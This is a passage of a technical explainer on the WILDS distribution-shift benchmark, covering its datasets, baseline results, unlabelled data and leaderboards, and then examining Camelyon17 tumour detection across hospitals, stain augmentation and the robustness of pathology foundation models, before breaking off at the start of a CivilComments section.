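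Koh and colleagues selected the datasets by three criteria. A standard model had to perform much worse under the shift than without it. The split and the metric had to match a real use, which the team worked out with experts in each field. The training data also had to come from several domains, with each example labeled by domain. They call this last criterion potential leverage and include it because no model can cope with arbitrary shifts. For example, a model can learn that staining varies between hospitals if its training slides come from three hospitals rather than one.

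The datasets vary a lot in how many training domains they give a method to learn from. Camelyon17, the tumour dataset, has three training hospitals, while iWildCam has more than 200 cameras and OGB-MolPCBA has more than 40,000 scaffolds (clusters of molecules with a similar structure).

| Dataset | Input | Label | Domain | Test data | Metric |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| iWildCam | Wildlife camera photo | Animal species | Camera | New cameras | Macro F1 |
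| Camelyon17 | Lymph-node tissue patch | Tumour or normal | Hospital | A new hospital | Average accuracy |
| RxRx1 | Microscope image of cells | Genetic treatment, out of 1,139 | Experimental batch | New batches | Average accuracy |
| OGB-MolPCBA | Molecular graph | Results of 128 biochemical assays | Scaffold | New scaffolds | Average precision over the assays |
| GlobalWheat | Overhead photo of a wheat field | Boxes around wheat heads | Session (place, time, sensor) | New countries | Detection accuracy averaged over sessions |
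| CivilComments | Online comment | Toxic or not | Identities mentioned | Same identities, new articles | Worst-group accuracy |
| FMoW | Satellite image | Building or land use | Year and region | Later years, same regions | Accuracy in the worst region |
| PovertyMap | Multispectral satellite image | Asset wealth | Country, urban or rural | New countries | Lower of the urban and rural correlations |
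| Amazon | Product review | Star rating | Reviewer | New reviewers | Accuracy for the reviewer at the 10th percentile |
| Py150 | Python code | Next token | Code repository | New repositories | Accuracy on class and method names |

The first five datasets test only domain generalization, CivilComments tests only subpopulation shift, and the other four combine the two. In PovertyMap, for example, the test countries don't appear in training, but urban and rural areas both do, and the model has to do well on each.

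Several of the metrics emphasize cases that an overall average would hide. Macro F1 averages a separate score for each species, which combines the share of that species' photos the model finds with how often it is right when it names the species. A rare animal so counts as much as a common one, which suits ecologists who mainly want to monitor endangered species. PovertyMap's metric guards against models that can only tell cities from villages. The predictions of such a model might still correlate fairly well with wealth overall, but they would do badly within each type of area.

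The shift in RxRx1 arises because biologists run large experiments in batches. Small differences in temperature, humidity or reagent concentration make images of the same treatment look different from one batch to another. Each training batch contains one sample of every treatment, so the training set includes images of each treatment under 33 sets of conditions.

### Measuring the drop

A low score on the test domains may have a cause other than the shift. Suppose, in an example from Koh and colleagues, that a wheat-head detector trained on European fields does worse on North American ones. Wheat grows more densely in some regions than in others, and tightly packed heads are harder to detect, so even a detector trained on North American fields might do badly there.

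Write $A(S \to T)$ for the performance of a model trained on data from $S$ and evaluated on data from $T$. The drop that people usually report then splits into two parts:

$$
\begin{aligned}
A(\text{train} \to \text{train}) - A(\text{train} \to \text{test}) = {} & \underbrace{A(\text{train} \to \text{train}) - A(\text{test} \to \text{test})}_{\text{difference in difficulty}} \\
& + \underbrace{A(\text{test} \to \text{test}) - A(\text{train} \to \text{test})}_{\text{effect of the shift}}
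\end{aligned}
$$

Only the second part is performance lost by training on the wrong distribution. Measuring it directly would require a training set as large as the ordinary one but drawn from the test domains, and none of the ten datasets has that much test-domain data to spare.

The closest practical substitute is the mixed-to-test comparison. It replaces some training examples with examples from the test domains, which keeps the training set at a similar size, and evaluates the model on the remaining test-domain data. On GlobalWheat, ERM reached 63.3% this way and 49.6% when trained on the official training set, a gap of 13.7 points. Sagawa, Koh and colleagues (2021), in *Extending the WILDS Benchmark for Unsupervised Adaptation*, also report that ERM reached 77.8% on held-out images from the training domains and 50.5% on the test set, a gap of 27.3 points. This simpler comparison doubles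 the apparent effect of the shift, and about half of the drop seems to come from harder test fields.

That estimate is rough because the two comparisons come from different runs and use slightly different test images. Mixed-to-test may also understate what a specialized model could achieve, since one model has to fit both distributions. On PovertyMap, both comparisons give the same gap of 0.15 in correlation.

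The mixed-to-test comparison has another use. If one model can do well on both distributions, the drop isn't due to a task that is impossible for that type of model. Koh and colleagues use it for four datasets (RxRx1, GlobalWheat, FMoW and PovertyMap) and rely on weaker comparisons for the rest:

- **Train-to-train** evaluates the same model on held-out data from the training distribution. This is reasonable for iWildCam and Py150, where a random split assigned hundreds or thousands of cameras and repositories to training and test, so neither side should be systematically harder. It is less safe for Camelyon17, which has a single test hospital.
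- **Average** compares a model's average performance with its performance on the worst group or at the 10th percentile. CivilComments and Amazon use it because their individual groups are small.
- **Random split** shuffles all the data before dividing them. OGB-MolPCBA uses it for consistency with earlier work on the same molecules. It changes the test set as well as the training set, so it can't separate difficulty from shift either.

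The gaps are therefore not comparable across datasets. The average comparison produces a gap even when a model is equally accurate for everyone. Suppose a model rates reviews with an expected accuracy of 72% for every reviewer, and each reviewer has 100 reviews. Its measured accuracy would still vary by chance, and would be about 66% for the reviewer at the 10th percentile.

### The 2021 baselines

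The table below gives the results for ERM and three of the methods designed for distribution shifts. The team chose settings for every model using a separate OOD validation set. The numbers are percentages except for PovertyMap, where they are correlations.

| Dataset | ID comparison | ERM, ID | ERM, OOD | CORAL, OOD | IRM, OOD | Group DRO, OOD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| iWildCam | Train-to-train | 47.0 | 31.0 | 32.8 | 15.1 | 23.9 |
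| Camelyon17 | Train-to-train | 93.2 | 70.3 | 59.5 | 64.2 | 68.4 |
| RxRx1 | Mixed-to-test | 39.8 | 29.9 | 28.4 | 8.2 | 23.0 |
| OGB-MolPCBA | Random split | 34.4 | 27.2 | 17.9 | 15.6 | 22.4 |
| GlobalWheat | Mixed-to-test | 63.3 | 49.6 (51.2 on the full test set) | – | – | 47.9 |
| CivilComments | Average | 92.2 | 56.0 | 65.6 | 66.3 | 70.0 |
| FMoW | Mixed-to-test | 48.6 | 32.3 | 31.7 | 30.0 | 30.8 |
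| PovertyMap | Mixed-to-test | 0.60 | 0.45 | 0.44 | 0.43 | 0.39 |
| Amazon | Average | 71.9 | 53.8 | 52.9 | 52.4 | 53.3 |
| Py150 | Train-to-train | 75.4 | 67.9 | 65.9 | 64.3 | 65.9 |

ERM loses performance on all ten datasets, and the other methods recover some of it only on CivilComments, the only dataset with pure subpopulation shift. On the other nine datasets, 24 of the three methods' 25 results are below ERM's. The exception is CORAL on iWildCam, which improves on ERM by 1.8 points, not much larger than the standard deviation of 1.3 between ERM runs.

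Many of the 24 losses are also too small to mean much. On FMoW and Amazon, for instance, all three methods scored within about 2.5 points of ERM. But others are severe. IRM scored 8.2% on RxRx1, where ERM scored 29.9%, and 15.6% on OGB-MolPCBA, where ERM scored 27.2%. CORAL also scored more than nine points below ERM on OGB-MolPCBA.

Part of IRM's problem may be that its penalty has a trivial solution. A network that outputs zero for every input incurs no penalty, because multiplying zero by a slightly different number still gives zero. The penalty can therefore pull a network away from learning the task, which is already demanding with 1,139 treatments to distinguish. The molecule dataset has many domains but few examples in each. Its 437,929 molecules are divided among 120,084 scaffolds, fewer than four per scaffold on average, which is very little data for estimating how the best classifier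 or the covariance of the features differs between scaffolds.

CORAL is known to have trouble with unequal label frequencies, but they can't be the only reason it fails. On RxRx1, every training batch contains the same treatments in equal numbers, yet CORAL did slightly worse than ERM. Its one small gain was on iWildCam, where species frequencies vary widely between cameras.

Koh and colleagues point out that researchers had designed most of these methods for settings other than domain generalization, and were optimistic that later methods would make better use of the many domains in WILDS. The comparison with ERM also depends on how carefully each method is tuned. *Improving Baselines in the Wild* (2021) reports that minor changes to the training settings improved the baseline by a relatively large margin, mainly on FMoW.

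The hybrid datasets show that two shifts can make each other worse. On PovertyMap, moving to new countries widened the gap between urban and rural performance. On Amazon, however, performance varied about as much among familiar reviewers as among new ones.

### The datasets left out

Koh and colleagues examined and rejected several other datasets. The most instructive is a record of stops by the New York City Police Department under its stop-and-frisk policy. The task was to predict whether a pedestrian stopped on suspicion of carrying a weapon had one. The team opposes the policy and any machine-learning version of it, and used the data only as a realistic example of what happens in policing.

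Models performed very differently across racial groups and locations, as in a typical subpopulation shift, but training models specifically on the groups or locations with the worst performance did not shrink the differences. The groups with the worst performance also weren't rare, as Black and Hispanic pedestrians made up more than 90% of the stops.

This test is useful well beyond policing, because training only on the worst group is the extreme case of reweighting, with all of the weight on that group. If even this doesn't help, the group's low accuracy probably isn't caused by too little weight in training, and there is little reason to expect Group DRO or resampling to fix it. Koh and colleagues think the data are simply noisier for some groups, possibly because of biased policing. If an officer stops people on very weak grounds, the circumstances recorded for those stops are a poor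 guide to whether someone has a weapon. Earlier research found that Black people stopped on suspicion of having a weapon were five times less likely to have one than White people stopped for the same reason. A different training objective can't supply information missing from the records, though better data might help.

The team rejected ENCODE, a genomics dataset, for other reasons. Its task is to predict where regulatory proteins bind to DNA in a new type of cell. These proteins form different complexes in different cells, so the same DNA sequence can have different labels, which looks like concept shift if the sequence is the only input. The models also received a measure of how accessible the DNA is in each cell type, but this may not have been enough. The team generally found a gap between ID and OOD performance. However, the dataset failed the mixed-to-test sanity check because they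 couldn't train a model that worked on all cell types at once, even with every type in the training data. Some test splits were also much harder than others.

Other shifts were realistic but had little effect on performance. The team left out a dataset on recognizing objects from cars in different locations for this reason. Many of the shifts they tried on Amazon and Yelp reviews, including some over time and between product categories, also caused only modest drops. Some fields are missing because the available data are limited. Privacy law restricts the sharing of hospital records, and the standard fairness datasets are often small, with few features.

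For WILDS, Koh and colleagues selected datasets on which ERM did badly, so the performance drop on all ten doesn't show how often real shifts cause a drop. A hospital can't use this table to estimate the probability that its model will fail at another site. That would require a sample of realistic shifts chosen without looking at the results. The rejected datasets suggest that a fair number of those shifts would be mild.

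The weak results of CORAL, IRM and Group DRO are less affected by this selection, because the team selected for ERM's failures and not for theirs. If anything, large gaps leave more room for improvement, and requiring several labelled domains should favour methods that use such labels. But the selection does hide how much these methods lose when a shift is harmless. A method that gains five points under severe shifts and loses two under mild ones would look good on a suite of severe shifts. Researchers can partly check this, since the download collection listed in WILDS's *Dataset downloads* also contains the police, genomics and driving data.

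### Unlabelled data in WILDS 2.0

In December 2021 the team added 14.5 million unlabelled examples to eight of the ten datasets, making each 3 to 13 times larger. Labels are often the expensive part, since a pathologist has to mark tumours by hand, while a hospital accumulates slides in its normal work. The team added no unlabelled data to Py150, because code completion data always come with their labels (the next token is in the file), or to RxRx1, because unlabelled data are not typically available for that task.

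For most of the datasets, some of the unlabelled examples come from the test domains, though they don't overlap with the labelled test examples. A method can now use unlabelled slides from the new hospital before the evaluation, which makes the problem easier than domain generalization. iWildCam and CivilComments have no unlabelled data from the test domains. iWildCam's 819,120 unlabelled photos come from 3,215 additional cameras.

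Sagawa and colleagues tested three kinds of methods on these data:

- **Matching features.** CORAL compares the labelled training data with the unlabelled data. Domain-adversarial neural networks (DANN) do something similar with an auxiliary classifier that tries to tell the two apart, and penalize features that let it succeed.
- **Self-training.** The model predicts labels for the unlabelled examples and then trains on its own predictions. Pseudo-Label does this continuously. FixMatch adds the requirement that predictions stay the same when the image is strongly altered, for example by changing its colours. Noisy Student also trains on altered images, but first trains a teacher model to completion, uses it to label the data, and then trains a student on those labels.
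- **Pretraining.** The model first learns from the unlabelled data without any labels and then trains on the labelled data. SwAV does this for images by grouping different views of the same image together. Masked language modelling does it for text by predicting hidden words.

Only Noisy Student and SwAV produced clear gains, and only on Camelyon17 and FMoW. On the other datasets, ERM did at least as well without unlabelled data. Its average precision on OGB-MolPCBA was 28.3%, compared with 27.5% for Noisy Student and 19.7% for Pseudo-Label. On PovertyMap its correlation was 0.49, compared with 0.45 for SwAV and 0.30 for FixMatch.

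Faulty code is an unlikely explanation. Sagawa and colleagues ran the same implementations on DomainNet, a standard test in which a model trained on photos must recognize sketches, and every method they tried except CORAL beat ERM. FixMatch did very well on DomainNet but worse than ERM on both Camelyon17 and FMoW. One possible reason is that FixMatch starts to learn from its own labels while it is still poor at the task, so early mistakes at a new hospital can reinforce themselves, whereas Noisy Student waits until its teacher has finished training.

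The successful methods also depend on altering images in ways that leave the label unchanged. Changing an image's colours doesn't affect whether it shows a tumour, and such changes happen to imitate differences in staining. Suitable alterations are much harder to find for molecules or text, and cropping a photo of a wheat field can remove some of the wheat heads the model is supposed to detect. Pseudo-labelling also doesn't carry over directly to regression tasks such as predicting wealth. SwAV's pretraining doesn't involve the final task, so it should have avoided this problem, but it did worse than ERM on PovertyMap too.

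The unlabelled data contain useful information. For iWildCam, true labels existed for the extra photos, and ERM trained with them reached a macro F1 of 44.0, compared with 32.2 without the photos. The best method that used the photos without labels scored 32.1. Full labels reduced the shift gap only from 14.8 to 10.6 points, even though the extra photos came from thousands of other cameras. On the two text datasets, full labels raised performance by less than three points. Sagawa and colleagues take this as a sign that more data alone won't fix poor performance on subpopulations.

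### The leaderboards since 2021

In July 2021, Stanford AI Lab reported that Fish, a method that aligns the gradients of different domains, led on several datasets. When the unlabelled data arrived, Koh (2021), in *WILDS v2.0 Release*, announced a separate leaderboard track for methods that use them. The benchmark has hardly changed since. The WILDS home page still describes version 2.0, and the data have moved to a new host with the same splits and evaluation rules, so results from 2021 remain comparable with new ones.

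*Multiclass Classification on iWildCam WILDS 2.0 (OOD)*, an unofficial ranking by the tracking site Wizwand, lists later results on iWildCam. The highest macro F1 is 46, from FLYP, a method for fine-tuning large pretrained models, in December 2022. Plain ERM with a similarly large image model scores 41.4, more than ten points above the 2021 baseline. CORAL combined with a newer technique reaches 34.6. Most of the progress on this dataset therefore seems to come from larger pretrained models, with a smaller contribution from the training method.

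The ranking also includes November 2022 reruns of FixMatch (35.2) and ERM (33.3), so unlabelled data may have failed to help on iWildCam in 2021 partly because of the settings. The ranking is unofficial and may miss better results, and none of its leading entries is newer than August 2023. It gives only OOD scores, so the shift gap may remain even though a score of 46 is close to the 47.0 that ERM achieved on familiar cameras in 2021. A larger model probably does better on familiar cameras too.

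## Tumour detection in a new hospital (Camelyon17)

Camelyon17 contains 455,954 image patches from 50 microscope slides of lymph-node tissue, ten from each of five hospitals in the Netherlands. The slides show breast cancer that has spread to the lymph nodes. Pathologists outlined the tumours by hand, and Koh and colleagues then divided the slides into overlapping patches of 96 by 96 pixels, each covering tissue a little under a tenth of a millimetre wide. A patch counts as tumour if its central 32 by 32 pixels contain any tumour. A normal patch has no tumour there and at least 20% normal tissue.

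In the original Camelyon17 challenge, the task was to determine each patient's cancer stage, and slides from all five hospitals appeared in both training and test data. WILDS separates the hospitals:

| Split | Hospitals | Slides | Patches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | Three | 30 | 302,436 |
| ID validation | The same three | The same 30 | 33,560 |
| OOD validation | A fourth | 10 | 34,904 |
| Test | A fifth | 10 | 85,054 |

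The WILDS team picked the test hospital because its patches looked the most distinctive, so the drop there is closer to a bad case than an average one. The ID score is also inflated. Neighbouring patches are only 32 pixels apart and share two thirds of their area, so a model may have seen most of an ID validation patch during training. Part of the gap between ID and test accuracy may therefore come from new patients and slides, which would cause errors even at a hospital in the training data. WILDS has no ID test set because in practice nobody would have labels for only a random selection of a slide's patches.

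### How colour can mislead a network

Tissue is almost colourless under a microscope, so laboratories dye it. Haematoxylin turns cell nuclei blue or purple, and eosin turns most of the surrounding material pink. Hong (2026), in *Physics-Grounded Adversarial Stain Augmentation with Calibrated Coverage Guarantees*, attributes differences in slide colour between hospitals to reagent concentrations, staining protocols and scanners.

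Tumour and normal patches are equally common at each hospital, so the hospital alone doesn't help predict the label, unlike the background in Waterbirds.

Colour can still cause errors if the network uses it to tell tumour from normal tissue. Suppose that, on some scale of darkness, normal patches average 60 and tumour patches 40 at all three training hospitals. A cut-off at 50 works well there. If the test hospital uses less dye and every patch is 15 points lighter, normal patches average 45 and the network labels most of them as tumour. A network that relied on the size and shape of the nuclei would avoid this error, but both networks could have the same training loss, and ERM doesn't favour either. The cut-off would be less useful if the training hospitals had very different stains, but three hospitals may not differ enough.

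Factors other than stain may also cause errors. Koh and colleagues note that some hospitals see older or sicker patients, and that a cancer subtype may be rare at one hospital and common at another. Even within a hospital, a change of scanner or technician can affect a model.

### The 2021 results and their spread

Koh and colleagues trained each method ten times with different random seeds, which affect, for example, the network's starting parameters. The table gives the average accuracy in per cent, with the standard deviation across runs in brackets.

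| Method | ID validation | OOD validation | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 93.2 (5.2) | 84.9 (3.1) | 70.3 (6.4) |
| Group DRO | 93.7 (5.2) | 85.5 (2.2) | 68.4 (7.3) |
| IRM | 91.6 (7.7) | 86.2 (1.4) | 64.2 (8.1) |
| CORAL | 95.4 (3.6) | 86.2 (1.4) | 59.5 (7.7) |

All of these models are DenseNet-121 networks, a standard design for images, trained from scratch for five passes over the data. CORAL and IRM came first and ERM last at the validation hospital, but ERM came first and CORAL last at the test hospital. The search over settings had chosen the weakest available penalties for both IRM and CORAL.

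Some of this ranking could be chance. Only CORAL's deficit is clearly larger than the noise, and IRM's is borderline. Group DRO's average is 1.9 points below ERM's, but the standard deviations imply a standard error of about 3.1 points for that difference. If the true difference is 1.9 points, it would take roughly 100 runs of each method to establish it with reasonable confidence. If the runs follow a normal distribution, a single Group DRO run would beat a single ERM run about 42% of the time, and a single CORAL run would do so about one time in seven, despite CORAL's average being 10.8 points lower than ERM's.

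A researcher could also get a much better result just by choosing which run to report. The best of ten ERM runs would score about 80% on average, ten points above the mean. Because of this variability, the WILDS leaderboard requires ten seeds for Camelyon17 and only three for the other datasets.

Koh and colleagues note that some runs do well at both familiar and new hospitals, but that the training and validation data aren't enough to identify them reliably. One reason is that they stopped each run at its highest accuracy on the validation hospital, which makes the runs' accuracies more similar there than elsewhere. Using held-out data from the training hospitals to decide when to stop gave worse results.

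The team also ran a small mixed-to-test comparison. They moved one of the test hospital's ten slides, with about 6% of the test patches, into the training set and tested on the other nine. ERM's accuracy rose from 71.0% to 82.9%, so at least 11.9 points of the drop seem to come from the shift. The true figure is probably higher, because one slide is a small sample of a hospital's work. Adding that labelled slide helped more than any of the three methods, but accuracy varied even more between runs, with a standard deviation of 9.8.

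### ERM baselines since 2021

Later papers report very different results for ERM on Camelyon17, and a weak ERM baseline can make an ordinary new method look good. Knowing how each team trained and scored its model makes the differences easier to interpret.

*Shortcut Invariance* (Pal, Varshney and Rai, 2025) tested a method for reducing reliance on features that correlate strongly with the label. *HypCBC* (Di Salvo, Doerrich and colleagues, 2026) compared many methods on top of DINOv2, a large network pretrained on natural images.

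| Source | Network | Choice of stopping point | Hospitals scored | ERM result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Koh and colleagues | DenseNet-121 from scratch | Best OOD validation accuracy | Test | 70.3% accuracy (6.4) |
| Hong | DenseNet-121 from scratch | Not stated | Test | 63.9% accuracy (11.3) |
| Pal and colleagues | Not stated; images reduced to 64 by 64 pixels | Not stated | Validation and test together | 81.6% accuracy (0.6) |
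| Di Salvo and colleagues | Frozen DINOv2 with a small trained classifier | After ten passes without improvement | Test | 98.3% AUC (0.1) |

Hong used the same network, learning rate and batch size as Koh's team, but trained for ten passes instead of five and ran five seeds instead of ten. Hong's result is 6.4 points lower, but runs vary so much that chance could explain the difference. Hong also calls the score slide-level, while Koh's team averages over patches, so the two scores may not measure exactly the same thing.

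Pal and colleagues' baseline score is 11.3 points higher than the 2021 one, but it includes the easier validation hospital. Pooling both unseen hospitals would raise the 2021 ERM result from 70.3% to 74.5% if every patch counted equally, and to 77.6% if each hospital did. The scoring alone could therefore explain between four and seven of the 11.3 points. The network and the smaller images may explain the rest.

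In that comparison, JTT scored 81.8% and LfF 80.8%, about the same as ERM. These methods probably upweight difficult training patches of any kind, and there is no particular reason to expect those to resemble patches from a hospital with a different stain.

Pal and colleagues' method reached 83.3%, 1.6 points above ERM, but its standard deviation is 2.1. They attribute the shift to a spurious correlation between hospital and label, but each hospital has equal numbers of tumour and normal patches. A correlation between slide and label is more plausible. Koh and colleagues balanced the labels within each hospital but not within each slide, so a slide with a large tumour may contribute mostly tumour patches. A network could then learn to treat that slide's colours as a sign of tumour.

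The 98.3% that Di Salvo and colleagues report is an AUC, not an accuracy. AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen tumour patch gets a higher score than a randomly chosen normal patch, and it doesn't depend on any cut-off. Suppose a classifier gives normal patches a score of 0.2 and tumour patches 0.8 at one hospital, but 0.6 and 0.9 at another. The AUC is perfect at both. But with a cut-off of 0.5, the classifier labels every patch at the second hospital as tumour, so its accuracy there is 50% if half the patches are normal. A change of stain can cause this error, so a classifier with a high AUC may not be ready to use at a new hospital.

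The AUC results are still useful for comparing methods. IRM and Group DRO both scored 98.2% and CORAL scored 98.3%, practically the same as ERM. These methods could change only a small classifier, since DINOv2 stayed fixed, and ERM left very little room for improvement. The test hospital was also no longer harder than the validation hospital, with an AUC of 98.3% compared with 97.1%, so the patches that look most distinctive to people are not necessarily the hardest for every network.

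Koh and colleagues anticipated part of this problem by creating two leaderboard tracks for Camelyon17. One requires training from scratch and bans colour-specific techniques, while the other allows pretrained networks and methods designed for stains. If a pretrained model reaches 90% accuracy, comparing that directly with the 70.3% from 2021 therefore doesn't show that its training method is better.

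### Stain augmentation

Stain augmentation randomly changes the colours of the training patches and keeps their labels. In the darkness example, each patch would become lighter or darker by a random amount each time it appeared in training. Normal patches would then often fall on both sides of 50, so the cut-off would cause errors during training as well as at the new hospital. This raises the training loss of a network that relies on darkness, but not that of a network that relies on the shape of the nuclei.

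IRM and CORAL have to use data from only three hospitals to identify which features are unstable. With stain augmentation, researchers already know that colour varies between hospitals and build this knowledge into the training data.

*Connecting Domains and Contrasting Samples* (Wei, Chen and colleagues, 2025) gives a more general reason why augmentation can help. Applied to hospitals, the argument is that a network that treats altered copies of an image alike will also treat patches from two hospitals alike if their altered copies look similar. The alterations have to be strong enough to create that similarity. In the paper's toy example, a representation learned on one domain got every example in a second domain wrong when the alterations were weak and every example right when they were strong. But on a real dataset of everyday objects, leaving strong augmentation out of the paper's method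 lowered accuracy only from 73.5% to 73.0%. Stronger alterations probably help most when they imitate the actual difference between the domains.

For stains, the difference has a simple physical description. In each colour channel, the brightness $I$ of a pixel is

$$I = I_0\, e^{-(w_H h_H + w_E h_E)}$$

where $I_0$ is the light entering the tissue, $h_H$ and $h_E$ are the amounts of haematoxylin and eosin, and $w_H$ and $w_E$ are how strongly each dye absorbs that colour. If some amount of dye lets through 50% of the green light, twice as much lets through 25%. Software can estimate the amounts of dye from a patch, change them and compute the new colours. Unstained background stays white, as it would on a real slide, whereas a general change of brightness would affect it too.

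Hong compared ten methods on Camelyon17, with five runs of each. The table lists eight of them, with standard deviations in brackets.

| Method | Treatment of the training images | Test accuracy | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CASA (Hong's method) | Worst stain change within a measured range | 93.9 (1.6) | 84.9 (0.9) |
| HED, strong | Large random stain changes | 88.4 (7.3) | 76.1 (13.5) |
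| RandStainNA | Random changes combined with stain normalization | 85.2 (6.7) | 57.6 (21.3) |
| HED, light | Small random stain changes | 80.4 (6.6) | 66.1 (10.3) |
| Macenko normalization | Every image converted to one reference stain | 78.0 (14.7) | 46.0 (17.5) |
| DANN | None; training discourages features that reveal the domain | 69.8 (4.1) | 53.1 (5.8) |
| ERM | None | 63.9 (11.3) | 36.1 (9.4) |
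| AdvST | Worst change of general colour, contrast and sharpness | 56.4 (7.1) | 31.7 (14.9) |

The strong random version of stain augmentation beat ERM by 24.5 points, about four times the standard error of the difference. This is much better evidence than the small differences between general-purpose methods on this dataset. The strength of the augmentation seems to matter, since the light version scored 8 points lower than the strong one. A hospital has no obvious way to choose the right strength in advance.

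CASA is meant to remove that choice. For each batch of patches, it searches for the stain change that raises the loss the most and then trains the network on the altered patches:

$$\min_{\theta} \max_{\delta \in B} \ell(\theta; (x_{\delta}, y))$$

Here $x_\delta$ is the patch $x$ after the stain change $\delta$, and $B$ is the set of allowed changes. The structure resembles Group DRO, but the worst case is a stain that the algorithm creates rather than one of the training hospitals. Training can therefore include stains that none of the three hospitals uses.

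Hong sets the limits of $B$ from 1,000 training images. These limits let the colour direction of the dyes rotate by up to 20.2 degrees and the amounts of dye change by up to 98.7%, from almost none to nearly double. Searching the same stain space for changes that lower the loss gave only 71.4%, so the improvement depends on training with difficult stains.

CASA's 5.5-point advantage over strong random augmentation is uncertain because its standard error is about 3.3 points. Its smaller spread across five runs is a more convincing advantage, and it matters to a hospital that will use only one trained network. However, both results come from one short paper by a single author, and all the test patches come from one hospital.

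Hong also claims to guarantee, with at least 95% confidence, that each stain parameter of a new hospital falls within the limits. The statistical result behind this assumes that new images come from the same distribution as the 1,000 images used to set the limits. Those images come from only three hospitals, and Koh's team chose the test hospital because its images looked different. The guarantee therefore doesn't cover the test hospital, though the limits may well be wide enough in practice.

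Stain augmentation can't correct for differences in patients or cancer subtypes. It also requires knowing the main cause of the shift and how to imitate it, which is harder for data such as X-rays from several hospitals.

### The hospital signal in pathology foundation models

Pathology foundation models are large networks pretrained on many unlabelled tissue images. A user can keep such a network fixed, use it to turn each patch into a list of features, and train a small classifier on them. However, pretraining tends to make a network capture any recurring pattern in the images, including those produced by a hospital's stain or scanner.

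PathoROB, a public benchmark, measures which of the two has more influence on the features. Grisi, van der Laak and Litjens (2026), in *A distributional robustness margin for pathology foundation models*, describe its main score, the robustness index, and apply it to 20 models. For each patch $i$, the index looks at the $k$ patches from other slides with the most similar features. It counts two kinds of neighbours: those with the same tissue type but from another hospital ($\text{SO}_i$), and those with the other tissue type but from the same hospital ($\text{OS}_i$). Then

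$$\text{RI} = \frac{\sum_i \text{SO}_i}{\sum_i (\text{SO}_i + \text{OS}_i)}$$

Suppose the 11 nearest neighbours of a tumour patch from hospital A are six tumour patches from A, three tumour patches from other hospitals, one normal patch from A and one normal patch from elsewhere. The index is the number of tumour patches from other hospitals divided by that number plus the number of normal patches from A, or 3/(3 + 1) = 0.75. It excludes the six tumour patches from A, because they could be close for either reason, and the normal patch from elsewhere, which shares neither tissue type nor hospital. An index near 1 means that tissue type affects closeness much more than hospital does, and an index near 0 means the reverse.

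Grisi and colleagues used 20,400 patches from Camelyon, a different selection from the one in WILDS. A nearest-neighbour classifier identified the tissue type with 93% to 99% accuracy and the hospital with 91% to 100%, depending on the model, so all 20 models strongly encode both. The index varied far more, from 0.01 to 0.84. The table shows eight of the models, with DINOv2 for comparison.

| Model | Tissue accuracy | Hospital accuracy | Robustness index | Median margin | Patches with a margin of zero or below |
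|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GenBio-PathFM | 98.3% | 92.7% | 0.84 | 0.19 | 9.2% |
| Virchow2 | 98.8% | 95.7% | 0.81 | 0.20 | 12.9% |
| CONCH | 97.1% | 95.4% | 0.66 | 0.20 | 22.5% |
| UNI2-h | 98.6% | 98.6% | 0.52 | 0.04 | 37.0% |
| Prov-GigaPath | 97.9% | 99.0% | 0.38 | 0.01 | 47.0% |
| UNI | 98.2% | 99.9% | 0.11 | −0.03 | 65.1% |
| Phikon | 95.5% | 100.0% | 0.01 | −0.20 | 90.5% |
| Hibou-L | 97.1% | 100.0% | 0.01 | −0.44 | 99.3% |
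| DINOv2-B (natural images) | 91.9% | 91.2% | 0.56 | 0.05 | 34.5% |

High tissue accuracy doesn't imply robustness. UNI and GenBio-PathFM recognize tumour equally well, but their robustness indices are 0.11 and 0.84. Pretraining on pathology images doesn't guarantee robustness either. DINOv2 has a higher robustness index than about half of the models pretrained on pathology images, although its tissue accuracy is the lowest of all.

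The last two columns come from a measure that Grisi and colleagues propose as an alternative to the index. They criticize the index for leaving out many patches. At $k = 11$, only 10% to 46% of the Camelyon patches have even one neighbour that counts, and which patches drop out depends on the model. Their margin instead searches as far as necessary to find the five nearest neighbours of each kind:

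$$\text{margin} = \frac{d_{\text{OS}} - d_{\text{SO}}}{d_{\text{OS}} + d_{\text{SO}}}$$

where $d_{\text{OS}}$ and $d_{\text{SO}}$ are the average distances to those neighbours. If tumour patches from other hospitals are at a distance of 0.2 and normal patches from the same hospital at 0.3, the margin is 0.2, which is the median for Virchow2. A negative margin means that the hospital matters more than the tissue.

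The new measure ranks the models almost exactly as the index does, with a rank correlation of 0.95. Its main advantage is that it gives a value for each patch. Thirteen of the 20 models have a positive median, but the worst tenth of patches has a negative average in every model. Virchow2 and CONCH have the same median, but the hospital dominates for many more patches in CONCH than in Virchow2.

How much this signal matters depends on the training data. Grisi and colleagues trained simple classifiers on the features while gradually strengthening the link between hospital and label. Models with higher margins lost less performance, with a rank correlation of 0.88 at hospitals seen in training and 0.64 at new ones. Such a link can easily arise, for example if a cancer centre contributes mostly malignant cases and a general hospital mostly benign ones. The WILDS training data have no such link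 at the hospital level, so a foundation model with a strong hospital signal might still do well there.

Weakening the hospital signal doesn't automatically improve results on balanced data either. Di Salvo and colleagues found that compressing the features to two dimensions made the hospital harder to predict, while the AUC for tumour remained as high as 99%. Their method, HypCBC, uses such a two-dimensional branch to guide the main classifier. It scored 98.33% at the WILDS test hospital, compared with 98.32% for ERM.

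Distillation, which trains a small model to imitate a large one, is a promising way to make the foundation models themselves more robust. Grisi and colleagues cite earlier work in which it improved robustness to stains and scanners. Their own results fit this. H0-mini, a distilled version of H-optimus-0, has an index of 0.74 and a median margin of 0.17, compared with 0.66 and 0.05 for the larger model.

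All of these measurements use frozen models, so they don't show how much of the hospital signal would remain after fine-tuning the whole network on labelled slides. Fine-tuning could also strengthen the signal if the labels were correlated with the hospitals.

ComBat, a correction method from genomics, takes the features a model has produced and shifts and rescales each one so that its average and spread match across hospitals. This could remove simple colour effects, but more complex differences in the features could remain, and the method requires a batch of slides from the new hospital. Like CORAL, it can also distort a useful tumour feature if tumour is more common at one hospital than at another. ComBat can allow for this difference if the labels are known, but a hospital that needs a tumour classifier usually doesn't have labels for its new slides.

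## Toxic comments and identity terms (CivilComments)

CivilComments is the only WILDS dataset with pure subpopulation shift. Every test group also occurs in training, whereas the tumour task tests models on a new hospital. The dataset contains 448,000 comments on online articles. At least ten crowdworkers reviewed each comment, and majority votes decided whether it counts as toxic and whether it mentions any of eight identities: male, female, LGBTQ, Christian, Muslim, other religions, Black and White.

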